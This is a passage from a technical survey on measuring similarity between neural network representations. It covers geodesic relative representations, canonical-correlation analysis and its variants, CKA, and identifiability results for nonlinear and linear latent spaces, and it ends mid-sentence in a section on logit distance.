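Yu and colleagues replace the cosines in relative representations with approximate geodesic distances to the anchor inputs. They divide the straight line between the latent vectors of an input and an anchor into small steps, decode every point and add up the distances between successive outputs. The result is never less than the geodesic distance, because the geodesic is the shortest path.

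This shortcut avoids a search for the shortest path. On 100 inputs from each of two image datasets, the energy of the straight path, which is closely related to its length, had a rank correlation of at least 0.99 with the energy of the geodesic. This fits the earlier finding that straight latent lines are often close to geodesics, although a high rank correlation does not show that the energies themselves are close. Yu and colleagues expect the approximation to get worse where curvature is high, typically far from the training data.

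The method matched inputs almost perfectly between the latent spaces of pairs of autoencoders trained from different random starts, using few anchors. It outperformed cosine-based relative representations and direct linear maps. With five anchors, the matches were good enough to fit a linear map that let one model's decoder reconstruct images from the other's encodings.

Image classifiers and similar models have no decoder that reconstructs the input, so the researchers used two other output spaces. The first was the logits, the raw class scores of a small classifier trained on top of each model. The second was a layer, with distances measured on a sphere, of a small network trained with Diet, a method that treats every training image as its own class. The table gives average results over pairs of pretrained vision models. The matching score is the mean of 1 divided by the correct image's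 rank, and the transfer score is the accuracy of a classifier trained on one model's relative representations and applied to another's.

| Dataset | Matching: cosine | Matching: logits | Matching: Diet | Transfer: cosine | Transfer: logits | Transfer: Diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.129 | 0.047 | 0.387 | 0.907 | 0.955 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.166 | 0.112 | 0.445 | 0.775 | 0.874 | 0.775 |
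| ImageNet | 0.221 | 0.412 | 0.566 | 0.549 | 0.501 | 0.479 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.135 | 0.280 | 0.523 | 0.531 | 0.595 | 0.559 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.068 | 0.025 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.590 | 0.416 |

Diet gave the best matching on every dataset, but cosine gave the best transfer on ImageNet. Logits did worse than cosine at matching on the three datasets with 100 classes or fewer and better on the two with 200 or more. This makes sense, because a few class scores contain little information to distinguish two images of the same class. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, since each geodesic version uses an extra network trained on the dataset and matching by cosine does not.

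If the classifier on top is linear, with weights W, its pullback metric is WᵀW at every point. The geodesic distance is then the Euclidean distance between logits, so any gain comes from a better inner product rather than from curvature.

### Which outer distance?

The difference between logits and Diet illustrates the main objection to pullback metrics, which is that the formula JᵀJ assumes the ordinary dot product is right in the outer space. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, write that the pullback "inherits the limitations of the ambient metric" (the distance in the outer space). Pixel distance, for example, matches human perception poorly, because shifting a detailed picture slightly can change most of its pixels.

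Their method pulls back distances from several layers of a vision network trained to resist adversarial changes, tiny alterations designed to mislead it. They argue that Euclidean distance in these layers is closer to human judgement. But the method still assumes a Euclidean distance, now in the vision network's hidden layers.

The objection is especially serious for MSA, because MSA pulls its metric back from the hidden layer itself. Suppose a two-unit hidden layer copies two input coordinates exactly. Tripling the first unit and dividing its outgoing weights by three leaves the outputs unchanged, but it changes the pullback metric from the identity to diag(9, 1). The MSA similarity between the two versions is then √(1/9) ≈ 0.33, so MSA is affected by the same arbitrary scaling as cosine similarity.

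Moving the assumption to the outer space can still help if that space is less arbitrary than the latent space. All autoencoders trained on the same images produce pixels in the same order and on the same scale. If an invertible function φ transforms the latent space and the decoder undoes φ before decoding, the path φ(γ) produces the same images as γ. The two paths therefore have the same length, so geodesic distances do not change under any smooth nonlinear reparametrisation.

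Yu and colleagues' shortcut loses part of this advantage. A nonlinear φ usually bends straight lines, so the straight path in the new latent space produces different images from the straight path in the old one. The measured length can then change even though the geodesic distance does not. The shortcut is safe when straight paths are close to geodesics in both spaces, which has to be tested empirically.

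For models that output probabilities, the Fisher information matrix can replace Euclidean distance in the outer space. It measures how easily data could distinguish two nearby distributions, and it does not depend on the units or coordinates of the data. However, it captures only differences that affect the output probabilities. Yu and colleagues also warn that it may work badly in classifiers because training tends to shrink each class towards a single point in the latent space (neural collapse).

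## What does canonical-correlation analysis put right?

Canonical-correlation analysis (CCA) compares two representations without assuming that they share axes or scales. It finds the weighted sum of one model's units and the weighted sum of the other's that have the highest Pearson correlation over the inputs, then finds the next best pair, and so on. *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (Hotelling, 1936) introduced the method for any two sets of measurements on the same sample. If each set contains only one variable, the result is the absolute value of their Pearson correlation.

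### Deriving the canonical correlations

Let X and Y be representation matrices for the same n inputs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Centre both tables by subtracting each column's mean.
2. Compute the covariance matrices C_X = XᵀX/(n − 1) and C_Y = YᵀY/(n − 1), and the cross-covariance C_XY = XᵀY/(n − 1). For weights a and b, the correlation between the lists Xa and Yb is aᵀC_XY b / (√(aᵀC_X a) · √(bᵀC_Y b)).
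3. Whiten both sides by substituting a = C_X^(−1/2) u and b = C_Y^(−1/2) v. The correlation becomes uᵀMv / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖), where M = C_X^(−1/2) C_XY C_Y^(−1/2).
4. Take the singular values of M. The largest, ρ₁, is the highest value that uᵀMv can reach when u and v have length 1, so it is the first canonical correlation. The next, ρ₂, is the highest correlation between weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair. There are p canonical correlations, where p is the smaller of the two widths.

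In the earlier example, two models have the same two uncorrelated units up to a 45-degree rotation, so no unit in one model correlates above 0.71 with any unit in the other. If the units have variance 1, whitening changes nothing, and M is the table of correlations between units, with rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). M is a rotation matrix, so both its singular values are 1, and CCA finds the perfect match that comparing single units misses.

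Two averages turn the canonical correlations into one score, the mean and the mean squared canonical correlation:

ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_p)/p

R² = (ρ₁² + … + ρ_p²)/p

The second, R², is the share of variance that linear regression explains when we whiten the narrower representation and predict its columns from the other.

Neither score changes if we replace X with XA for an invertible matrix A. Any weighted sum of the new columns, (XA)a, is also a weighted sum of the old ones, X(Aa), and any weighted sum of the old columns, Xa, equals (XA)(A⁻¹a). X and XA therefore have the same weighted sums, so their highest correlations with weighted sums of Y's columns are also the same. The same is true if we transform Y, and centring removes any shift of the origin. So the rotations between models and the free scales within them, which can give a cosine almost any value, don't affect CCA.

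*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats a unit's activations on n inputs as one vector in n-dimensional space, and a layer as the subspace that its units' vectors span. Canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between two such subspaces. CCA therefore still relies on cosines, but it computes them in a space whose axes are the inputs, which both models share.

### Dropping the weak directions

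Plain CCA treats all directions alike, including those that contain only noise. Suppose two layers each have 200 directions, of which 50 match perfectly and 150 contain unrelated noise. With enough inputs, the canonical correlations are 50 ones and 150 values near zero, so their mean is about 0.25, even though the layers match in every direction that isn't noise.

To avoid this, Raghu and colleagues proposed singular vector CCA (SVCCA). It first keeps just enough of each representation's highest-variance directions to account for 99 per cent of the variance. It then applies CCA to what remains and uses the mean canonical correlation as the score. In the example, if the noise is weak enough, the first step removes it and the score rises to about 1.

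The first step also makes the calculation more stable. Whitening divides by the standard deviation in each direction, so without that step, small errors in a direction with almost no variance would become large ones.

However, SVCCA loses part of CCA's invariance, because rescaling a direction changes its variance. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units with variances of 1 and 0.005. The second accounts for about 0.5 per cent of the total variance, so SVCCA drops it. Multiplying this unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged but raises the unit's variance to 0.5, so SVCCA keeps it. SVCCA remains invariant to rotations and uniform scaling.

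Raghu and colleagues ran most of their experiments on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They applied SVCCA to two networks trained from different random starts, then restricted a layer's output to the directions that matched best between the two networks. In a fully connected layer with 512 units, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer, without retraining. It took far more units to reach that accuracy when they were chosen at random or for high activity. Even 100 well-chosen units could not match the first 20 SVCCA directions, which suggests that each direction was spread over several units.

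This experiment is good evidence that the matched directions matter, because it measures accuracy rather than similarity. The discarded directions may still matter for tasks the classifier was not trained on, so the experiment does not show that they contain only noise.

Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer during training with its final state. Layers near the input settled first, in both a plain convolutional network and a residual network (one with connections that skip layers). The researchers therefore tried freezing the lower layers one after another during training, which saved computation and appeared to improve accuracy on new images. When they compared matching layers in two trained networks of the same design, the first and last layers were similar across the networks, and the middle layers were less so.

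### Weighting the directions instead

In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) found that many canonical correlations between a layer and its final state were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They compared the 100 directions that matched best midway through training with the 100 that matched worst. The best-matched directions stayed stable for the rest of training, while the worst-matched ones kept drifting, so the researchers regarded the drifting directions as noise.

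Their method, projection-weighted CCA, keeps every direction but gives more weight to those that account for more of the layer's activity:

score = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

Here xⱼ is the list of unit j's activations over the inputs, and hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum that CCA found in the same layer, scaled to length 1. The weights αᵢ add up to 1.

One test of the weighted score used artificial data with 200 units and 2,000 data points. Some dimensions contained a shared signal, and the rest contained weaker, unrelated noise. As the share of signal dimensions fell, the plain mean of the canonical correlations fell sharply. SVCCA underestimated the shared structure less than the plain mean did, and the weighted score stayed nearly level.

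The weights use only one of the two representations, so swapping X and Y can change the score. Each weight is also a sum of absolute dot products with individual units, so a rotation can change the weighted score even though the ρᵢ remain invariant. Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring both the dot products and the correlations removes this dependence on the units' axes. The score then equals the share of variance in X that a linear regression on Y explains.

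Morcos and colleagues used canonical-correlation analysis to compare networks that generalise with networks that memorise. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. In the later layers, the generalising networks were more similar to each other than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were about as different from each other as from the generalising ones. Cosine and Euclidean distance did not reveal this difference, probably because each network had learned its own linear transformation of a similar solution.

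Morcos and colleagues also found that wider networks converged to more similar representations than narrow ones, which Kornblith and colleagues later confirmed with a different measure. Across groups of networks, the correlation between test accuracy and CCA distance was −0.96. Morcos and colleagues suggest that similarity between networks could predict accuracy without a separate test set. But the groups differed in width, which may have affected both accuracy and distance, so the correlation does not show that similarity predicts accuracy among networks of the same size.

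In another experiment, 200 networks with the same design but different learning rates fell into five clusters by CCA distance. Almost the same clusters had appeared in an earlier study that measured how well the networks performed after units were removed. Since the two methods measure different properties, the agreement suggests that the clusters are real.

### When every representation gets the same score

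CCA needs many more inputs than the representations have coordinates. Kornblith and colleagues proved that when there are no more inputs than coordinates, any measure that ignores invertible linear maps gives all full-rank representations the same score, however it combines the correlations.

The theorem concerns two tables X and Y with n rows and p columns, both of rank n, so no row is a weighted sum of the others and p is at least n. If a measure s does not change when an invertible linear map is applied to its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for any representation Z.

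The proof constructs an invertible matrix A that turns X into Y:

1. If p is larger than n, add p − n rows to X that are at right angles to all its existing rows and linearly independent of each other. This gives a p × p matrix X′ that has an inverse. Extend Y to Y′ in the same way.
2. Let A = (X′)⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible because both of its factors are.
3. Then X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation say that XA = Y.
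4. By invariance, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Suppose two models each represent a dog, a cat and a truck as three linearly independent vectors. One model places the dog next to the cat, and the other places it next to the truck. An invertible matrix turns one arrangement into the other, so canonical-correlation analysis treats them as the same.

CCA needs one fewer independent column to reach this point because it centres the columns. Each centred column sums to zero, so with n inputs the columns lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. If X has n − 1 linearly independent columns after centring, their weighted sums can reproduce every centred column of Y exactly. Every canonical correlation is then 1, even if Y consists of random numbers.

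Convolutional networks can easily meet the condition by accident because they apply each filter at many positions in an image. A layer with 16 filters and 32 × 32 positions has 16,384 outputs per image, more than the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Some layers have more outputs than the training set has images. Kornblith and colleagues consider it unnatural for a measure to require more examples than were used to train the network.

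### Unrelated representations do not score zero

The score is too high even when n is well above the number of coordinates. Suppose two representations, X and Y, each have d linearly independent columns after centring, and are unrelated, so that every way of pairing their rows is equally likely. Whitening X makes its centred columns orthogonal, each with length 1. The mean squared canonical correlation is then the average squared length of these columns after projection onto the span of Y's centred columns.

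Centred lists live in n − 1 dimensions, of which Y's subspace covers d. Since all pairings are equally likely, no direction is favoured, and the projection keeps on average a fraction d/(n − 1) of each list's squared length. So

expected R² = d/(n − 1)

For d = 100, this is 0.10 with 1,000 inputs and 0.50 with 200. At n = d + 1 it reaches 1, so the scores are perfect for any data.

The mean canonical correlation is higher still, because a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square. The table gives approximate values for two unrelated sets of 100 coordinates filled with normally distributed noise.

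| Inputs | Mean squared correlation | Mean correlation | Largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

With 200 inputs, the largest correlation is exactly 1. Two 100-dimensional subspaces of a 199-dimensional space must share at least one direction, because 100 + 100 is more than 199. Even with ten times as many inputs as coordinates, noise produces a canonical correlation of 0.6. A score therefore means little without the value for unrelated data, which an analyst can also estimate by shuffling the rows of one table.

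For layers of widths p₁ ≤ p₂, the same argument gives an expected score of p₂/(n − 1), which depends on the larger width but not the smaller. A layer can therefore score higher against a very wide layer than against its true counterpart.

### Finding the matching layer

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten networks of the same design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer in one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another. A sensible measure should pick the layer at the same depth. They compared nine layers, leaving out the final class scores, so guessing would succeed about 11 per cent of the time.

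They ran a similar test on the encoders of ten Transformers trained to translate English into German. Each encoder had 12 sublayers, so guessing would succeed about 8 per cent of the time. They read the representations at four points within each sublayer, and the table gives the lowest and highest of the four accuracies. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which they proposed, compares the two models' matrices of similarities between inputs.

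| Measure | Image networks (%) | Transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| CKA without normalisation | 22.2 | – |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
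| CKA with a Gaussian kernel, narrow | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel, medium | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel, wide | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

On the image networks, the CCA measures did about as well as guessing, and the mean correlation did much worse. Changing how much variance SVCCA keeps did not help. On the Transformers, the same measures did about as well as CKA.

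Layer width probably explains much of this contrast. The Transformer layers all had the same width, so none had an advantage, and the comparison used 75,804 tokens. The image networks' layers ranged from 16,384 outputs near the input to 64 near the end. When a layer with 2,304 outputs is compared with an unrelated layer on the 50,000 training images, the expected R² is 0.33 if the unrelated layer has 16,384 outputs, but only 0.05 if it has 2,304. The wide early layers therefore had an advantage as candidate matches, which could lower the accuracy below that of guessing.

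Later work supports this explanation. In *Latent Functional Maps* (2024), Fumero, Maiorca and colleagues repeated the test with ten new CIFAR-10 networks, but first averaged each filter's output over all positions in the image. This average pooling made CCA more numerically stable and improved its results over the original test. *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022) also warns that treating every position of a convolutional layer as a separate column artificially inflates CCA scores. In Kornblith and colleagues' network, pooling would leave at most 64 columns per layer, so the expected R² on unrelated data would be about 0.001.

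The poor results on image networks therefore come partly from how the tables were constructed, and don't show that CCA is useless for such networks. Morcos and colleagues had already averaged over positions when they compared generalising and memorising networks. However, pooling discards information about where in the image a feature appears, so two layers can agree after pooling even if their features appear in different places. CKA matched the layers without pooling.

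### Should every direction count equally?

More inputs reduce the sampling bias, but we still have to decide whether a comparison should ignore scale. Suppose two representations each have ten uncorrelated directions, five with variance 100 and five with variance 1. The mean squared canonical correlation is 0.5 whether they share only the five high-variance directions or only the five low-variance ones. Linear CKA, which weights directions by their variance, would give 0.9999 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

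Raghu and colleagues accept the algebraic case for ignoring scale, whereas Kornblith and colleagues want to keep scale, partly because it is useful in practice. For example, methods that transfer the style of one picture to another rely on distances between hidden vectors. When Kornblith and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, the directions with the largest variance accounted for most of what the networks shared. In a 64-unit layer just before the class scores, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

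In the Transformer test, each sublayer normalises its input and then multiplies every unit by a learned factor. CCA, scored by the mean squared correlation, had an accuracy of 87.8 per cent both before and after this multiplication, while the accuracy of linear CKA rose from 78.6 to 95.6 per cent. The learned factors therefore contained information about which sublayer was which, and this information was consistent across networks.

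Weak directions can still matter. An important feature may have little variance because it is absent from most inputs, and a comparison weighted by variance would almost ignore it. CCA is better than such a comparison for testing whether two models contain the same linearly readable information, including information in weak directions, but worse for testing whether they place inputs at similar distances from each other.

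There are also intermediate options. Klabunde and colleagues describe a family of measures that whiten only partly, controlled by a number α between 0 and 1. Before looking for the best rotation, these measures multiply the centred table by

αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2)

With α = 0, whitening is complete and, as with CCA, the measure is unchanged by any invertible linear map. With α = 1, there is no whitening, and only shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling leave the measure unchanged.

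Another option, canonical ridge, adds a constant κ to the variance in every direction before whitening. A direction whose squared singular value in the centred table is λ then gets the weight λ/(λ + κ). If κ = 1, the weight is 0.99 for λ = 100, 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.01 for λ = 0.01, so weak directions count for gradually less, whereas SVCCA removes them abruptly. With suitable normalisation, the method equals CCA at κ = 0 and approaches linear CKA as κ grows. Kornblith and colleagues object that choosing κ by testing predictions on held-out data takes a lot of computation, and that the resulting score depends on the sample size and is harder to interpret.

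Many researchers now use CKA instead of CCA. *MIPIC* (2026), a paper on a method for training embeddings, says one reason is that CCA is sensitive to simple transformations of the features. This is wrong for invertible linear transformations, which don't change the result of plain CCA. It is partly true of SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA, which lose some of that invariance in order to reduce the influence of noise.

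## Where does canonical-correlation analysis fail in nonlinear latent spaces?

Canonical-correlation analysis (CCA) can undo any invertible linear difference between two latent spaces, but it cannot undo a nonlinear one. If the map between two representations is nonlinear, their canonical correlations can be close to zero even though each representation determines the other exactly.

### Doubling an angle

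Suppose the inputs are pictures of an object at angle t, with every angle in a full turn equally likely. One model represents each picture as X = (cos t, sin t) and another as Y = (cos 2t, sin 2t). Y is a function of X, because

cos 2t = cos² t − sin² t and sin 2t = 2 sin t cos t

All four coordinates have a mean of zero, so their covariances are averages of products. For example,

E[cos t · cos 2t] = ½E[cos t] + ½E[cos 3t] = 0

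because a cosine averages to zero over whole turns. The other three products also average to zero. The cross-covariance matrix is therefore zero, and so are both canonical correlations.

The two models differ in one respect. The angles t and t + 180 degrees have the same Y, so Y doesn't determine X. A score below 1 would be reasonable, but a score of 0 wrongly suggests that the models have nothing in common.

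As with the correlation of two neurons, the result depends on the inputs. If t ranges only from −45 to 45 degrees, the canonical correlations are 0.999 and 0.996, because the relation between X and Y is almost linear over this range.

### The twisted Gaussian

CCA can also fail when neither representation loses any information. Let z be a two-dimensional latent vector with a standard Gaussian distribution, so that its coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate each point by an angle that grows with its squared distance from the origin:

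w = R(c|z|²)z

Here R(θ) is rotation by θ radians, and c sets the strength of the twist. The twist turns a straight line through the origin into a spiral. Rotation preserves length, so |w| = |z|, and we can recover z from w using z = R(−c|w|²)w.

The twist doesn't change the latents' distribution either, because a standard Gaussian is spread evenly around every circle centred on the origin and the twist rotates each circle as a whole. Given standard Gaussian latents, a decoder that first undoes the twist therefore generates exactly the same distribution of images as the original decoder, so we can't tell which decoder is right, however much data we have.

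The canonical correlations between z and w follow in four steps:

1. Both vectors have uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, so whitening changes nothing. The canonical correlations are the singular values of E[wzᵀ].
2. On a circle of radius r, the average of zzᵀ is (r²/2)I. Therefore E[wzᵀ] = E[(r²/2)R(cr²)].
3. Let s = r²/2, which has the density e^(−s) for a two-dimensional standard Gaussian. If we write a rotation by θ as multiplication by the complex number e^(iθ), the average becomes ∫ s e^(2ics) e^(−s) ds = 1/(1 − 2ic)², with s running from 0 to infinity.
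4. Multiplying by this number rotates a vector and scales it by the number's absolute value. Both singular values equal that absolute value, so

ρ₁ = ρ₂ = 1/(1 + 4c²)

The canonical correlations are 0.96 for c = 0.1, 0.5 for c = 0.5 and 0.2 for c = 1. At c = 1, a linear regression of one representation on the other explains only 4 per cent of the variance (0.2²), although a nonlinear formula would explain all of it. A weak, noisy linear relation could give the same correlation.

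### Why data do not determine nonlinear latents

The twist is an instance of a known problem in independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering independent hidden variables from observed mixtures of them. When the mixtures are linear, the variables can be recovered in many cases. According to Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, the data leave a rotation undetermined if the hidden variables are Gaussian, but non-Gaussian variables remove this ambiguity.

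*On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that nonlinear independent component analysis always has infinitely many solutions unless the mixing function is restricted. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the construction behind this result, which gives, for any two variables x₁ and x₂, a function g(x₁, x₂) that is independent of x₁.

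We cannot identify the true hidden variables from independence alone, because different pairs of independent variables can contain the same information. For example, take people's height and weight, and replace each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height, and the height and percentile together determine the weight. We could instead keep the weight and replace each height with its percentile among people of the same weight. This also gives two independent variables that together determine the original height and weight.

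Locatello, Bauer and colleagues extended this argument to generative models in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). They proved that for any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions preserve the joint distribution while making each new coordinate depend on all the old ones almost everywhere. A method that uses only the data therefore cannot distinguish the original latents from the mixed ones.

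The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, but Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. They tested current methods by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true latents.

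Training can nevertheless strongly favour some solutions. In *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) generated data by applying an approximate twist to Gaussian latents. They then started a variational autoencoder at the correct solution, with the twist as the decoder and its inverse as the encoder. During training, the model moved away from this solution and ended at a simple rotation or reflection of the data.

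Two such autoencoders would probably agree with each other up to an orthogonal map and get a high CCA score, even though neither would have found the true latents. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes statistical from structural identifiability. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training gives the same representation up to a simple transformation, which is all that a comparison of two models needs. Structural identifiability means that the representation also matches the hidden variables that generated the data.

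### The mean correlation coefficient

To test whether a model has recovered the true latents, researchers generate data from known latents and often compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Buchholz and Schölkopf define it for d true latents Sᵢ and d learned ones Ŝⱼ as

MCC = max over π of (1/d) Σᵢ |ρ(Sᵢ, Ŝ_π(i))|

where ρ is the Pearson correlation across inputs and π is a one-to-one matching of true to learned latents. An MCC of 1 means that every learned latent is a copy of a true one, up to its order, scale, sign and origin.

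A low MCC is harder to interpret. None of the following changes loses information:

| Change to two independent standard Gaussian latents | MCC | Canonical correlations |
|---|---|---|
| rotate by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1 and 1 |
| cube each latent | 0.77 | 0.77 and 0.77 |
| twist with c = 1 | 0.16 | 0.2 and 0.2 |

CCA corrects for the rotation, but it has the same trouble as the MCC with the other two changes.

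A model can also have a fairly high MCC and still miss a latent. If it recovers nine of ten latents perfectly and misses the tenth, its MCC is still at least 0.9. The problem is worse when the latents are correlated. Suppose two true latents have a correlation of 0.9 and a model learns only the first, which it stores twice. The MCC is then (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95, although the model has lost everything that distinguishes the second latent from the first.

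For real data, the true latents are usually unknown. Researchers can instead compute the MCC between two trained models, but this measures only whether the models agree, so it can be 1 even if both make the same mistake.

### Maps that nearly preserve distances

Assuming that the decoder preserves small distances can rule out twists. A map is a local isometry if its Jacobian J satisfies JᵀJ = I everywhere, which means that it preserves the length of every tiny step. A local isometry from a d-dimensional space to itself can only rotate, reflect and shift the space, by a nineteenth-century result of Liouville. So if two decoders are local isometries onto the same data surface, their latent spaces can differ only in these ways.

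The twist is far from a local isometry. It turns neighbouring circles by different angles, which shears the space between them. With c = 1, at the average squared distance from the origin, |z|² = 2, it stretches tiny steps in one direction by a factor of 4.2 and shrinks them in another by the same factor.

Buchholz and Schölkopf proved that the conclusion survives small violations of the assumption. Let Θ measure how far the true decoder's Jacobian and its inverse are from a rotation, averaged over the latent space. Among all decoders that generate the observed data, the analyst chooses the one closest to a local isometry. The latents s′ of this decoder are then related to the true latents s by

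s′ = As + b + h(s)

where A is a rotation, b is a shift, and the size of the nonlinear remainder h is at most a constant times Θ. If the true latents are also independent and non-Gaussian and meet some technical conditions, linear ICA can find the remaining rotation, and the MCC is at least 1 − CΘ² for some constant C. Halving Θ thus cuts the guaranteed shortfall to a quarter. However, the researchers acknowledge that finding the required decoder is a difficult optimisation problem.

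Nelson and colleagues proved a related result that applies to hidden layers in general. They assume that training fixes the network's outputs, as happens with squared error and unlimited data. They also assume that the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Two trained networks' hidden vectors then agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

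ε = k√(2L + L²)

where k does not depend on the model. The square root is about 0.46 for L = 0.1 and 0.14 for L = 0.01, so a tenfold reduction in L makes the bound only about three times smaller. The stretching condition is difficult to test, although several common training techniques push networks towards it. In their experiments, off-the-shelf pretrained models also had nearly matching representations, and ICA removed much of the remaining linear difference.

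### When theory predicts a linear relation

For the last hidden layer of many models, a linear relation follows without any assumption about distances. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models that give a label y the probability

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

where f(x) is the last hidden vector for input x, with M coordinates, and g(y) is the output vector for label y. This family includes ordinary classifiers and language models such as GPT-2, whose labels are tokens. The function f may be a network of any depth. The proof is short:

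1. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two labels a and b is f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)), because the normalising constant cancels.
2. If a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities, then f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) for every input x.
3. Choose M pairs of labels and make the differences between their output vectors the columns of two M × M matrices, L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x).
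4. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = Af(x) with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ. The same matrix A works for every input.

All canonical correlations between the two layers are then 1, provided that their coordinates vary independently enough for the calculation.

The matrices can be invertible only if there are at least M + 1 labels. The smallest GPT-2 model meets this requirement, with 768 coordinates and about 50,000 tokens. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 64 units in its last hidden layer doesn't, because it has only ten labels. The differences between its ten output vectors span at most nine dimensions, so the hidden vectors can change in the other 55 in any way, including nonlinearly, without affecting the predictions. Kornblith and colleagues found that two such layers shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions, which is consistent with this.

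Roeder and colleagues tested the prediction with CCA. In a simulated task with 18 classes and two-dimensional hidden vectors, the mean canonical correlation between two networks reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 to match a given upper half of an image to its lower half, using small patches from each. Networks from different random starts became more linearly similar with more training, more data and more hidden units (from 64 to 8,192).

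They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last hidden layers were much more correlated across models than three earlier layers, as the theory would suggest. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this test, because the four models differ in width and predictions. But they used the same sentences and kept the same number of directions at every layer, so CCA's sampling bias is unlikely to explain the difference.

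Linear maps also work well between layers that the theorem doesn't cover. Sadeghi and Becker used linear maps to transfer probes between families of language models with most of their accuracy intact, and Godfrey and colleagues used them to join halves of different CIFAR-10 networks. This is good evidence that much of what such models share is linearly related. It doesn't rule out a nonlinear relationship in the rest, because a probe uses only one direction, and the later half of a network may work despite errors in its input.

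### Similar predictions, different representations

The proof requires the two models to give exactly the same probabilities, which separately trained models almost never do. Whether nearly equal probabilities are enough depends on how we measure the difference between them. A common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p, p′) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y)/p′(y))

averaged over inputs. Minimising the usual cross-entropy loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's.

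Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their representations are far from linearly related. In their construction, each label has an output vector of length ρ, and the hidden vectors for its inputs cluster around the same direction. The second model has the same clusters but assigns them to different labels. If the labels lie around a circle, "truck" might sit between "car" and "ship" in one model and between "car" and "horse" in the other.

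As ρ grows, both models assign almost all probability to the same label for each input, and the KL divergence falls towards zero, but the hidden vectors don't change. In a simulation, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 lowered the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001.

The KL divergence is small despite the difference because it weights each label's log-ratio between the models by the label's probability. Suppose one model gives three labels the probabilities 0.998, 0.0019 and 0.0001, and another model swaps the last two. The ratio of the second label's probability to the third's changes from 19 to 1/19, but the KL divergence is only 0.005. Making both small probabilities ten times smaller would leave these ratios the same but reduce the divergence to 0.0005.

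Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10 with only two coordinates in the last hidden layer. In one pair of networks, the truck cluster had different neighbours in each network. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of 0.55.

This pair shows that equally good classifiers can have different representations. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1 in both directions, so the pair doesn't show whether this also happens when the divergence is small. Two coordinates also leave little room for the clusters, which limits how many classes can be neighbours. A wider layer might remove this limit. In a separate test on artificial data, the networks' other layers ranged from 16 to 256 units wide, and wider networks produced more similar probabilities and representations.

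### A distance between logits

In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaced the KL divergence with a distance that counts unlikely labels fully. Let u(x) be the list of a model's logits f(x)·g(y) for all labels, shifted so that they sum to zero. The squared logit distance between two models is

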